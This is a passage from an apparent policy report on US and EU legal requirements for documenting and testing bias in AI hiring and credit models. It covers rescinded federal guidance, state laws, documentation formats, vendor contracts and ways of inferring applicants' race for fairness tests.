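The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) may soon rescind these guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring, which evidently means the Uniform Guidelines. Rescission would remove the record-keeping instructions and the federal four-fifths rule, but it would not change Title VII. Employers would still have to prove job-relatedness in court, with less official advice on how to do so. New York City's bias audits would also continue, because a city law requires them.

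On 21 July 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 report, an annual count of a company's workforce by sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories. Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 must file it. The agency considers the data "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" and a substantial burden (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It has used the reports to set its enforcement priorities and to inform some investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

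An EEO-1 report counts employees, not rejected applicants, so it cannot reveal a biased CV screener by itself. It can show outsiders that a company employs unusually few women in a job category, which may be a reason to look at how it hires.

The EEOC has also withdrawn its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with a criminal history, as Colvin (2026) reported on 8 October 2026 in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. An employer whose software filters on criminal records can no longer cite that guidance as the agency's current view, but a rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim.

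### Software in medical records

The most detailed federal list of model documentation comes from a health regulation. Since 1 January 2025, developers of certified electronic health record software have had to give users "source attributes" for each predictive model they supply as part of it. The 31 attributes cover the model's purpose and output, its training data, uses to avoid, whether it takes race or other demographic details as inputs, how the developer tried to ensure fairness, its test performance, and how often the developer updates it. They include measures of fairness on test data, which hardly any other US rule calls for.

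The source attributes are meant for the hospital or clinician using the software, not a regulator. The rule doesn't cover a model that an insurer uses to refuse treatment, or one that a hospital runs outside its certified record system. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed deleting the source-attribute requirement as part of a deregulatory package, so a developer should check whether the deletion is final before designing a file around those attributes.

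### The argument over disparate impact

Defenders of the federal changes rely partly on the wording of the statutes. According to Husch Blackwell, the CFPB reasoned that the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in the Fair Housing Act and the federal age discrimination law because both contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA, by contrast, prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, which the CFPB reads as a reference to intent. The regulation's effects test drew on legislative history, which the CFPB concluded could not override the text.

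For employment, the main federal document is a 9 June 2026 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office questions whether the EEOC's reading of Title VII is constitutional, because the office argues that this reading pressures employers into race-based decisions. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related and impose disparate-impact liability only where a practice has "no plausible job-relatedness". Under that standard, an employer could defend almost any CV screener without a validity study.

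Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports the reply of a group of former EEOC officials. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that the opinion offers no evidence of the pressure it describes. The opinion also relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The former officials call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

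The textual argument is much stronger for ECOA than for Title VII. Congress expressly added disparate impact and its burdens of proof to Title VII in 1991, and an executive-branch legal opinion cannot remove them. The argument about pressure on employers is harder to dismiss, because an employer worried about a lawsuit could equalise its selection rates without checking whether its test is valid. A demographic-parity constraint does something similar. But Title VII doesn't require equal rates. An employer can keep a valid test despite a disparity unless the plaintiff shows a workable alternative, so good validation records protect an employer at least as much as equal selection rates do.

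The retreat binds only federal agencies, so other plaintiffs can still sue. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce civil-rights protections in employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, would have come closer than any other state law to the EU model. It imposed a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required risk management, impact assessments and notices to the attorney general. Colorado never implemented it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and dropped all of those requirements.

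The new statute covers software whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person, in areas including employment, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the result. A recommendation to interview someone easily qualifies, even if a recruiter makes the decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the vendor must give the employer the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of its training data as far as the vendor knows them, its known limitations and risks, instructions for use and human review, and any information the employer needs for its own notices.

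The employer must tell applicants that it uses the system. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it, and to describe the applicant's rights to correct inaccurate data and request a human review. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the result and may not simply defer to the system. Both companies must keep records of compliance.

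None of these documents has to contain a selection rate. The vendor must disclose *known* limitations and risks, so it probably has to tell the employer if it tests its screener and finds a gap between men and women, but it has no such finding to disclose if it never tests. The repealed act's impact assessments would have made it harder to remain unaware of such a gap.

The documents may still determine who pays when an applicant sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. SB 26-189 divides liability by fault, and a vendor generally isn't liable if the employer used the system outside its intended or documented use. The law also voids contract terms that shift liability for one party's own discrimination to the other party. If the vendor's instructions say that the score suits office jobs and the employer applies it to warehouse jobs, the instructions and the employer's logs would be central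 evidence in a dispute between the two companies.

The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. In April 2026 x.AI challenged the old act in federal court. The court barred the attorney general from investigating or acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after it rules on x.AI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. If the court hasn't ruled by January, the employer will have duties that the attorney general cannot yet enforce. Individuals have no right to sue under the statute itself.

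The attorney general must also adopt rules on the content of the notices by 1 January, and published interim drafts on 6 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber objects that this promise is not binding. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

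Insurers in Colorado follow a separate law, SB 21-169 of 2021, which governs their use of outside consumer data and of models built on that data. SB 26-189 generally treats insurers that comply with that law as compliant. The governance regulation under SB 21-169 first covered life insurers and, since October 2025, also covers car and health insurers. They must keep an inventory of their data sources and models, document how they tested for unfair discrimination, including the methods, results and any corrections, and report to the Division of Insurance every year. Colorado therefore requires more evidence about fairness from life insurers than from employers.

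### California

Two sets of California regulations apply to the running example, one about privacy and one about employment discrimination.

The privacy regulations require a business to complete a risk assessment before it starts certain kinds of processing, including the use of automated technology for a significant decision such as hiring. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. The assessment must describe the purpose of the processing, the logic of the technology and its assumptions, the benefits, the possible harms to consumers and the safeguards. A business may need to consider unlawful discrimination as one of these harms, but the regulations do not prescribe a test for it.

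Section 7157 of the regulations requires a business to send the California Privacy Protection Agency the number of assessments it carried out, the kinds of processing and personal information they covered, and an executive's declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, that it did them. Commentators disagree about whether the state also receives the full assessment or a summary, but the section doesn't require a business to submit either routinely. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, and the business then has 30 calendar days to hand them over. The first submission, for assessments from 2026 and 2027, is due by 1 April 2028. Processing that began before 2026 needs an assessment by 31 December 2027.

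California's notice and access rights for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's statute, but California sets a higher threshold. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making. A system falls outside the definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If a recruiter in San Francisco actually does this with a CV screener's output, the California rules don't cover the screener, but Colorado's statute would still cover it if a colleague in Denver did the same. The employer needs logs of what its recruiters did to prove whether the California rules apply.

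An employer whose system falls outside the definition may still need a risk assessment, because processing sensitive personal information separately triggers one. If the employer collects applicants' race to test the model for bias, the test itself probably requires an assessment.

Where the rules apply, an employer must normally let applicants opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human. It need not do so if it uses the technology solely to assess a person's ability to do the job and the technology works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The rules prescribe no form of proof for this exception, but an employer that relies on it without testing the technology by group would have little evidence to show the agency.

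The employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, address testing more directly. Although they don't require employers to test, they make evidence of anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence", relevant to a discrimination claim and to the defence against it. The quality, scope, recency and results of the tests are also relevant, as is the employer's response to them. A three-year-old test of an earlier version would thus count for little. Employers must preserve the system's input and output data.

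### New Jersey and Illinois

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate impact rule on 15 December 2025. It covers employment, housing, lending, public accommodations and contracting, and its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders' underwriting. The rule determines what an organisation would have to prove if someone challenged its model, but it doesn't prescribe an audit file.

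On 3 September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike the rule down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the complaint. The association says that, under the rule, a plaintiff suing a lender could rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also says that in housing and home lending, the business would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. No judge had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported in early September. If the association is right, a mortgage lender would want a record of every alternative model it tried and why it rejected each one.

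Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring and other employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected class. It also prohibits them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Employers must tell applicants and employees that they use AI for these purposes, but the amendment doesn't require a bias audit.

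An older and much narrower Illinois law does require figures. If an employer relies solely on AI analysis of a video interview to decide whom to invite in person, it must send the state's commerce department a yearly report on the race and ethnicity of the applicants it invited, those it didn't invite and those it hired. The department then reports whether the data suggest racial bias. The employer can avoid this duty by having a recruiter watch some of the videos and help decide whom to invite.

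The federal government may challenge state rules. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July 2026 federal proposal that singles out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had already repealed the ban.

### When the file is evidence against its owner

A fairness-aware model creates a legal problem that an ordinary one does not. If the vendor adjusts the model because of a gap between men and women, the record of the adjustment may look like evidence of disparate treatment, but if the vendor finds the gap and leaves the model alone, the test report may support a disparate-impact claim.

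The law is clearest about group-specific thresholds. Since 1991, section 703(l) of Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even when the employer means well. If a CV screener counts as such a test, which seems likely, an employer that sets a lower cut-off for women to achieve equalized odds breaks the law, and its threshold log is proof of the violation. Group-specific thresholds are therefore the worst adjustment method for hiring in the United States, though they may be the neatest mathematically.

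Constrained training is harder to judge. The vendor's model doesn't use an applicant's sex when it makes a recommendation, and it applies the same procedure to everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few black candidates had passed. An employer could take such a step only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court said an employer may consider how to design a fair test before using it. A vendor could argue that training a model is a form of test design, and that no applicant yet had a result that could be taken away.

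A rejected man could answer that the vendor trained its algorithm to equalise selection rates by sex, and that the algorithm did so by changing whom it recommended. The phrase "otherwise alter the results" in section 703(l) might cover that. The Supreme Court has never applied section 703(l) or *Ricci* to a training constraint. A parity constraint is probably riskier than removing an input that disadvantages women and does not predict job performance, because the vendor can defend the removal without mentioning sex.

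The EU file makes this worse because, under Annex IV, a good German file would state that the vendor gave up some accuracy to bring selection rates for men and women together. A plaintiff in California who obtained the file in discovery would have the vendor's own statement of the central fact in a disparate treatment case.

Doing nothing to reduce a disparity is also risky. Suppose the vendor trained twenty candidate models. The most accurate was right 81% of the time, with an impact ratio of 0.74 for women, and another was right 80% of the time, with a ratio of 0.91. If the employer knew of both and insisted on the first, a plaintiff might use its records to prove that it refused a less discriminatory alternative, and to argue that it intended the disparity. Proof of intent could cost the employer more, because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination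 but not for disparate impact alone.

Federal policy now makes it riskier for lenders to resolve this dilemma by favoring an underserved group. The Regulation B rule prohibits for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to groups that lenders have underserved. *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development has been investigating Wells Fargo's programs to expand homeownership among households of color, and that a coalition of states opposed the inquiry in a letter to the bank. A lender's record of helping one group may thus prompt a federal investigation, while a state official may ask why the lender stopped helping that group. The mortgage bankers complain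 of a similar conflict in New Jersey, where they say the surest way to avoid liability is to make a race-conscious choice that federal law forbids.

Some organisations respond by testing only through their lawyers. Attorney–client privilege can protect an analysis made to obtain legal advice, as it did for Workday's bias tests, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a plaintiff's expert who gets the decision logs and demographic data can calculate the same selection rates. An organisation also can't normally use a favourable test in its defence while withholding the rest as privileged. This is a real disadvantage in California, where a lack of testing evidence is relevant under the regulations.

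ECOA's privilege for lenders' self-tests rarely covers a model audit. It protects only tests that generate new information, such as sending pairs of pretend applicants to a branch, and only if the lender takes corrective action when it finds a likely violation. Most lenders would test a scoring model by statistically analyzing existing loan files, which the privilege doesn't cover.

Refusing to test is therefore a poor choice, even though several of these rules seem to reward it. The employer can probably defend its decisions better if it has the model tested before use, compares alternatives, chooses among them for job-related reasons, and records those reasons at the time. It should avoid separate cut-offs. It should also ask the vendor for a version of the model trained without the existing parity constraint. Comparing the two versions would show how many recommendations the constraint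 changed and whether the people it favoured were less qualified.

### Law, document, recipient and status

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Document | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk guidance (SR 26-2, OCC Bulletin 2026-13) | Records of development, validation and monitoring | Bank examiners | Issued 17 April 2026; not enforceable |
| Regulation B and Fair Credit Reporting Act | Adverse action notice | Refused applicant | In force; the effects test ended 21 July 2026, with lawsuits pending |
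| Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Selection figures by group; validity evidence | EEOC, on request | Proposed rescission sent to the White House |
| EEO-1 rule | Annual workforce count | EEOC | Abolition proposed 21 July 2026 |
| Federal health-IT rule | Source attributes of predictive models | Users of certified record software | Applied from 1 January 2025; deletion proposed December 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Vendor's technical documentation | Employer or other deployer | From 1 January 2027; enforcement suspended during x.AI's lawsuit |
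| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices before use and after rejection | Applicant | As above; detailed rules still in draft in October |
| Colorado SB 21-169 | Governance and testing records; annual report | Division of Insurance | In force for life, car and health insurers |
| California privacy regulations | Risk assessment | Kept by the business; full report to the state on request | In force since 1 January 2026; first summary data due 1 April 2028 |
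| California privacy regulations | Notice and access information on automated decisions | Applicant | From 1 January 2027 |
| California employment regulations | System data; any evidence of bias testing | Civil Rights Department or court | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| New Jersey disparate impact rule | No set form; evidence that justifies the practice | Division on Civil Rights or court | Adopted 15 December 2025; lawsuit filed 3 September 2026 |
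| Illinois Human Rights Act | Notice of AI use | Applicants and employees | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois video interview law | Annual figures by race and ethnicity | State commerce department | In force since 2022 |

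## Writing the technical documentation

A vendor that sells its CV screener in all four places can write one set of technical documentation that satisfies Annex IV, the most detailed of the lists, and draw the shorter documents from it. This is simpler than writing a separate document for each law. For example, Colorado requires the vendor to describe intended uses, training data and known limitations, all of which have counterparts in Annex IV. Annex IV prescribes contents but no layout, so the vendor has to choose or design one.

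### What the existing formats cover

Researchers proposed several documentation formats before the AI Act existed. Timnit Gebru and colleagues devised the datasheet, a set of questions about a dataset: why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who maintains it. A 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short summary of a model and its test results. In the same year, a team at IBM proposed the FactSheet, which describes a whole AI service and adds information on provenance, safety and security. The team based it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard.

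For the AI Act itself, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, wrote three linked templates, for data, models and applications.

| Format | Content relevant to fairness | Main omissions | Legal items it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Who is in the data, and who labelled it | The model, its thresholds and its results | Annex IV, 2(d); Colorado's training-data categories |
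| Model card | Intended use, fairness constraints, thresholds, results by group | Reasons for choices, rejected alternatives, signed test reports | Parts of Annex IV, 1(a), 2(b), 2(g) and 3; Colorado's intended uses and limitations |
| FactSheet | The supplier's account of the service's purpose, performance and safety | Most of the development history | Parts of Annex IV, 1 and 3; instructions for use |
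| TechOps | Sources of bias, tests, adjustments and trade-offs | Details specific to one sector, such as hiring | Most of Annex IV |

Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for the description of training data, so that format fits easily. Model cards fit less well. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces the original list of fields, which includes fairness constraints and decision thresholds but has no field for the reasons behind them. It also allows for training data details that "may not be possible to provide in practice". Under Annex IV, a vendor that trained its own model cannot omit those details on that ground.

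The bias section of the TechOps model template follows the stages at which a developer can intervene and ends with the trade-offs. Lucaj and colleagues recommend freezing each version of a document so that readers can later see what the developers knew at the time. One of their example documents, for a model that traces people's outlines in photographs, reports that the model's performance differs detectably by body shape, but not by gender or skin tone. It advises developers who build on the model to test their whole system, because small errors can grow as they pass through other components. Lucaj and colleagues present the templates as sufficient for certifying compliance, but they tried them out with 15 researchers and practitioners and no regulators.

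*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, November 2026) provides a more specific aid for hiring software. Working with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Several of them fill the gaps in a model card by covering which technical solutions the provider compared and rejected, which groups the system cannot handle properly, and who decided what a "best" candidate is. The questions assume that the provider uses a ready-made language model without training it further, so they skip point 2(d) on training data. The vendor in the running example would have to add that point back. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the questions in real use.

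*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs each documentation requirement with clauses in international standards and a way to verify it. For design specifications, an assessor checks whether the documents trace them to risks and requirements. A vendor could reasonably use the TechOps templates as an outline and the Punzi questions to check for missing information.

### A draft for the CV screener

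The draft below uses the test figures from the earlier example of 1,390 men and 1,181 women. All the other details are invented.

| Field | Draft entry | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Release 4.2 recommends applicants for interview for office jobs in Germany and the US. A recruiter decides. Not for warehouse jobs or promotions. | 1(a) |
| Groups tested | 1,390 men and 1,181 women, by self-reported sex; 212 of them applied in Germany. Ethnicity, age and disability not tested, because the data lack them. | 2(g), 3 |
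| Measure and reason | Demographic parity. Only recruiters' ratings show who was qualified, and two recruiters who rated the same CVs agreed on 81% of them. | 2(b), 4 |
| Alternatives rejected | No constraint: impact ratio of 0.777 for women. Equalized odds: depends on the recruiters' ratings. Separate cut-offs: probably unlawful in US hiring. Randomised models: identical CVs could get different results. | 2(b) |
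| Adjustment applied | Fairlearn grid search, for sex only. Of 40 candidate models, the most accurate one whose selection rates for men and women were both within one percentage point of the overall rate. | 2(a), 2(b) |
| Accuracy lost | Right about 2,009 of 2,571 applicants (78.1%), against 2,053 (79.9%) without the constraint. | 2(b), 3 |
| Remaining gaps | Recommends 70.0% of qualified women and 80.0% of qualified men, and 23.2% of unqualified women and 15.5% of unqualified men. | 3 |
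| Person responsible | M. Keller, head of model validation, signed test report R-118 on 9 November 2026. Next review by 9 May 2027. | 2(g) |

An auditor would probably start with the reason for the measure. The vendor rejects equalized odds because it doesn't trust the recruiters' ratings, yet it uses the same ratings to calculate the accuracy and the remaining gaps. This is defensible, since Annex IV requires accuracy figures and the vendor has no better labels, but the vendor should disclose it in the file. The small number of German applicants is a more serious problem, because the data have to reflect the place where employers will use the system.

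The full test report should also show how the constraint changed the results for each group. Suppose the unconstrained model recommends 400 of the 600 qualified women and 62 of the 581 unqualified ones, while the constrained model recommends 420 qualified and 135 unqualified women. Of the 93 additional women, only 20 are qualified according to the ratings. A vendor seeing these figures might drop the constraint and look for whatever makes the model miss qualified women. It might also be tempted to omit the comparison, since a rejected man in California could quote it, but an inspector with access to the test data can recalculate the results, and the omission would then look deliberate.

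Much published documentation is far less specific. A typical vague entry would be:

> We regularly test the model for bias and have found no significant differences between men and women.

An auditor can do very little with this. It omits the version, the date, the data and the measure, and "significant" could refer to a statistical test or to someone's opinion. On the figures above, the sentence is arguably true of selection rates and clearly false of error rates. An entry that an auditor could check would be:

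> In test R-118 of release 4.2 on 9 November 2026, the model recommended 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%) and 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%), an impact ratio of 0.979.

The auditor can recount the recommendations, rerun the stored release on the same data, and ask Keller about any difference. The second entry is narrower than the first because it covers only selection rates for two groups in one test.

### How complete published documentation is

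Most large counts of model documentation come from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models, often with a model card. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared two snapshots of the site. A section on risks, including bias and limitations, appeared in 17% of 32,111 cards in October 2022 and 14% of 461,181 cards in July 2024. About 85% of the 2024 sections contained no substantive information, mostly because the developer had left the default template text in place. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the 2024 total, had substantive information about risk.

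In a newer count limited to models with more than 100 downloads, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automatic documentation tool on 97,940 models. The tool found datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Documentation was better where the developer had also published research. The tool found limitations for 49% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, against 7% of models with neither. It found no intended use or ethical considerations for any model, which is hard to believe and probably reflects how it extracts text. The study has no separate figure for bias.

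*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives a much higher figure, with about 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards addressing bias and fairness, though often superficially. Its sample was small and spanned different types and sizes of model, whereas the July 2024 count covered every card on the site, presumably including many for abandoned experiments. The two results are therefore compatible, and both suggest that the presence of a bias section is a poor guide to its content.

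These counts cover developers on Hugging Face, most of whom write documentation voluntarily and give their models away. They don't measure the audit files of companies that sell hiring software, whose customers and lawyers may demand more. But a vendor that builds on a public model will often find that the documentation field it needs is empty.

Lucaj and colleagues report from the TechOps interviews that practitioners without legal training were largely unaware of what the AI Act requires them to document. Some developers did not see why anyone would want their hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The interviews also suggested that developers would mainly record what software captures automatically while they code.

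Some tools draft documentation automatically. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drafts a risk report for a model from other models' cards and records of real incidents. In the study, 50 developers had to argue for adopting a model in a hiring application, and 74% preferred the tool's report to an ordinary model card for this task. Such a report can help a vendor notice something it had overlooked and should test for, but it cannot replace the test, because it is based on other developers' documentation and incidents elsewhere.

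### Machine-readable evidence

Another kind of automation records the test itself. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a format that the US standards agency NIST developed for cybersecurity. The federal programme that authorises cloud services already requires it. OSCAL stores both a control (a requirement that someone can check) and the result of the check as structured text that a program can read.

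Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties for AI. For the CV screener, the process would run as follows:

1. A compliance officer writes a control stating that the impact ratio for women must be at least 0.8. The properties record the metric, the threshold, the reason for the threshold, the stage at which the check runs, and whether a failure is only logged, triggers a warning or stops the training.
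2. Further properties link the control to a numbered entry in the vendor's risk register, such as sex discrimination in recommendations, and to the planned remedy. The law enters here as well, since the control belongs to a plan for a particular article, such as Article 10.
3. A developer adds a few lines to the training script. When the script runs, the software calculates the ratio, compares it with the threshold and writes down the result.
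4. In the same folder, the software saves a list of the code libraries and digital fingerprints of the data and the trained model. A fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file.
5. If the check fails, the software opens a risk entry and a repair task.

An auditor who starts from a result of 0.979 can follow links one way to the risk and the legal article, and the other way to the training run and its data. In an ordinary written report, someone has to maintain those links by hand.

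Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was a simple credit-scoring model trained on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. It passed four of five controls, but the ratio between age groups was 0.286, below the threshold of 0.50. The developers then reweighted the data by gender. Afterward, approval rates for men and women differed by 1.2 percentage points, and accuracy was 79.5%. The reweighting did not address the age gap, which remained an open repair task. The second system was a ready-made model that marks organs and other structures in CT scans. The software produced 37 results for this model across groups of patients.

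The credit example also shows how a precise record can mislead. The results table gives the gender ratio in the original data as 0.818, which passes the 0.80 threshold. The text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. Those rates match the shares of women and men labelled as *bad* credit risks in the dataset (109 of 310 and 191 of 690), so the 0.787 ratio seems to compare unfavourable outcomes. For good credit risks, the ratio would be 0.897, and women would be the disadvantaged group. None of the 16 properties records which outcome counts as favourable, so a vendor that adopts the format should add a property for this.

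Similarly, the software can confirm that someone entered a reason in the property for justifying a threshold, but not that the reason applies. The example cites the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, to justify a limit on a European credit model.

Cilla Ugarte founded the company that makes the software. The two trials showed that the software runs and produces valid files, but they did not show that an auditor found the files useful. Regulators would still have to recognise the format before they could rely on it. For now, a vendor could use the software to produce the test results and the links between them, and write the reasons, rejected alternatives and trade-offs itself.

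### What the employer needs from the vendor

The employer could complete only a small part of the draft above. It knows its jobs, recruiters and applicants, but only the vendor knows the training data, the constraint and the alternatives it rejected. The instructions for use that the AI Act requires, and the documents that Colorado requires, contain less than the full technical documentation. If the vendor first sold the version before December 2027, it may owe a German employer no AI Act documentation because of the exemption for older systems. The employer would then have to rely mainly on its contract to get any.

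The vendor may have the same problem with its own supplier if it builds on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues explain that the AI Act entitles the vendor only to fairly general information about such a model and reserves the detailed account of its training and design choices for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models largely keeps this division. The written agreement under Article 25(4) is meant to fill the gap. The AI Office may recommend standard terms for the agreement, but Punzi and colleagues report that the office has not published any. Sample clauses exist elsewhere, including a set for public procurement drafted with the Commission's support.

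A vendor is still responsible for testing outcomes when the model is closed. Punzi and colleagues list tests that need no access to a model's internals, such as submitting varied applicant profiles or removing one item from a CV to see whether the score changes.

The employer's contract should secure at least the following:

| What the employer needs | What the contract should require |
|---|---|
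| Evidence about the version it uses | Results by group, with counts, for every release, including failed tests; a full description of any fairness adjustment |
| A check of its own | Permission to test the system on its own applicants, and to give an independent auditor access under a confidentiality agreement |
| Warning of changes | Notice before the vendor changes the model, a cut-off or a supplier's model, with the old version available until the employer has tested the new one |
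| Help in meeting legal deadlines | Answers within about ten days, to leave time within the 30-day limits in Colorado and California |
| Records that outlast the contract | Export of all decision logs and documentation in a usable format, and storage of past releases for an agreed period |
| Facts from further up the chain | Matching promises from the vendor's own suppliers |

The contract should also state who owns the applicant data and who may demand it, a question that decided part of the evidence dispute in the Workday case. A promise to pay the employer's legal costs can't replace these clauses, because it gives the employer nothing to show an inspector and may be void in Colorado.

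A small employer may not get all of this from a large vendor, just as a vendor may get little from the company behind its language model. The employer should insist on the logs and permission to test, because with those it can calculate selection rates without the vendor's help. Outside testing won't reveal which alternatives the vendor rejected or why, so the employer should ask for that record before it signs, while it can still choose another product.

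## Obtaining demographic data for fairness tests

Comparing selection rates between two groups requires knowing who belongs to each. The test data for the CV screener record applicants' sex but not their ethnicity, age or disability, so the employer can't test for bias on those three attributes, however carefully it logs the scores. Leaving protected attributes out of the data doesn't prevent bias, because postcodes, schools and gaps in employment often differ between groups.

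An organisation can get missing demographic labels from the applicants, from other records, or from a separate group of test subjects, or it can infer them from names and addresses. The evidence generally gets weaker in that order, but law or cost often rules out the better sources.

### Asking, matching and sampling

An applicant's own answer is usually the best evidence of ethnicity, although US officials were slow to accept this. According to the EEOC (2026), employers filing the first EEO-1 reports in 1966 were instructed to identify race by looking at their staff and discouraged from asking directly. The agency made self-identification the preferred method only in 2005.

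The main weakness of self-reporting is that many people don't answer. If applicants who expect discrimination are less likely to reply, the measured gap could be too large or too small, though an analyst can calculate bounds on the gap that allow for the missing answers. The employer should hide the answers from recruiters and should ask before it makes a decision, since rejected applicants have little reason to reply afterwards.

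The results of a fairness test also depend on the choice of categories. The EEOC notes that its forms for public employers and schools counted people of Southeast Asian origin as white in the early 1970s, and that its 1978 instructions moved them to "Asian or Pacific Islander". A test that uses a single Asian category can't detect a gap between applicants of Korean and Indian descent.

Matching applicants to existing records avoids having to ask them for demographic data. Some US states, including Florida and North Carolina, record race on voter registrations. But many applicants aren't registered, and matching can mistake one person for another with the same name. An employer's personnel files are more reliable but cover only the people it hired, so they can't be used to calculate a selection rate.

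The employer could also recruit volunteers who state their ethnicity, age or disability and submit CVs to the screener. This would provide good demographic labels, but the volunteers may differ from real applicants, and there are usually few of them. With 200 volunteers in each of two groups and selection rates near 50%, the margin of error for the gap between their selection rates is about ten percentage points.

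### Inferring race from a name and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2009, estimates the probability that a person in the United States belongs to each racial or ethnic group. It works as follows:

1. The analyst looks up the surname in a Census Bureau table, which gives the racial make-up of the people who have it.
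2. The analyst finds the census area that contains the address, and the share of each group's national population that lives there.
3. For each group, the analyst multiplies the two figures.
4. The analyst divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

For surname s, area g and group r, the formula is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′), where the sum covers every group r′

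Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. These figures are invented.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Group members living in the area, per 100,000 nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 21.4% |
| Black | 0.35 | 6 | 2.10 | 75.0% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 3.6% |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white, but the address makes it much more likely that they are Black. The formula assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. The assumption fails if, for example, Asian Americans named Patel tend to live in different places from Asian Americans named Lee.

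The analyst can turn the probabilities into labels with a cut-off or use them as weights. With an 80% cut-off, this applicant would get no label and drop out of the test. With weights, the applicant counts as 0.75 of a Black applicant and 0.214 of a white one. The weighted selection rate for Black applicants is then the sum of the selected applicants' probabilities of being Black, divided by the same sum for all applicants.

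### How errors change the measured gap

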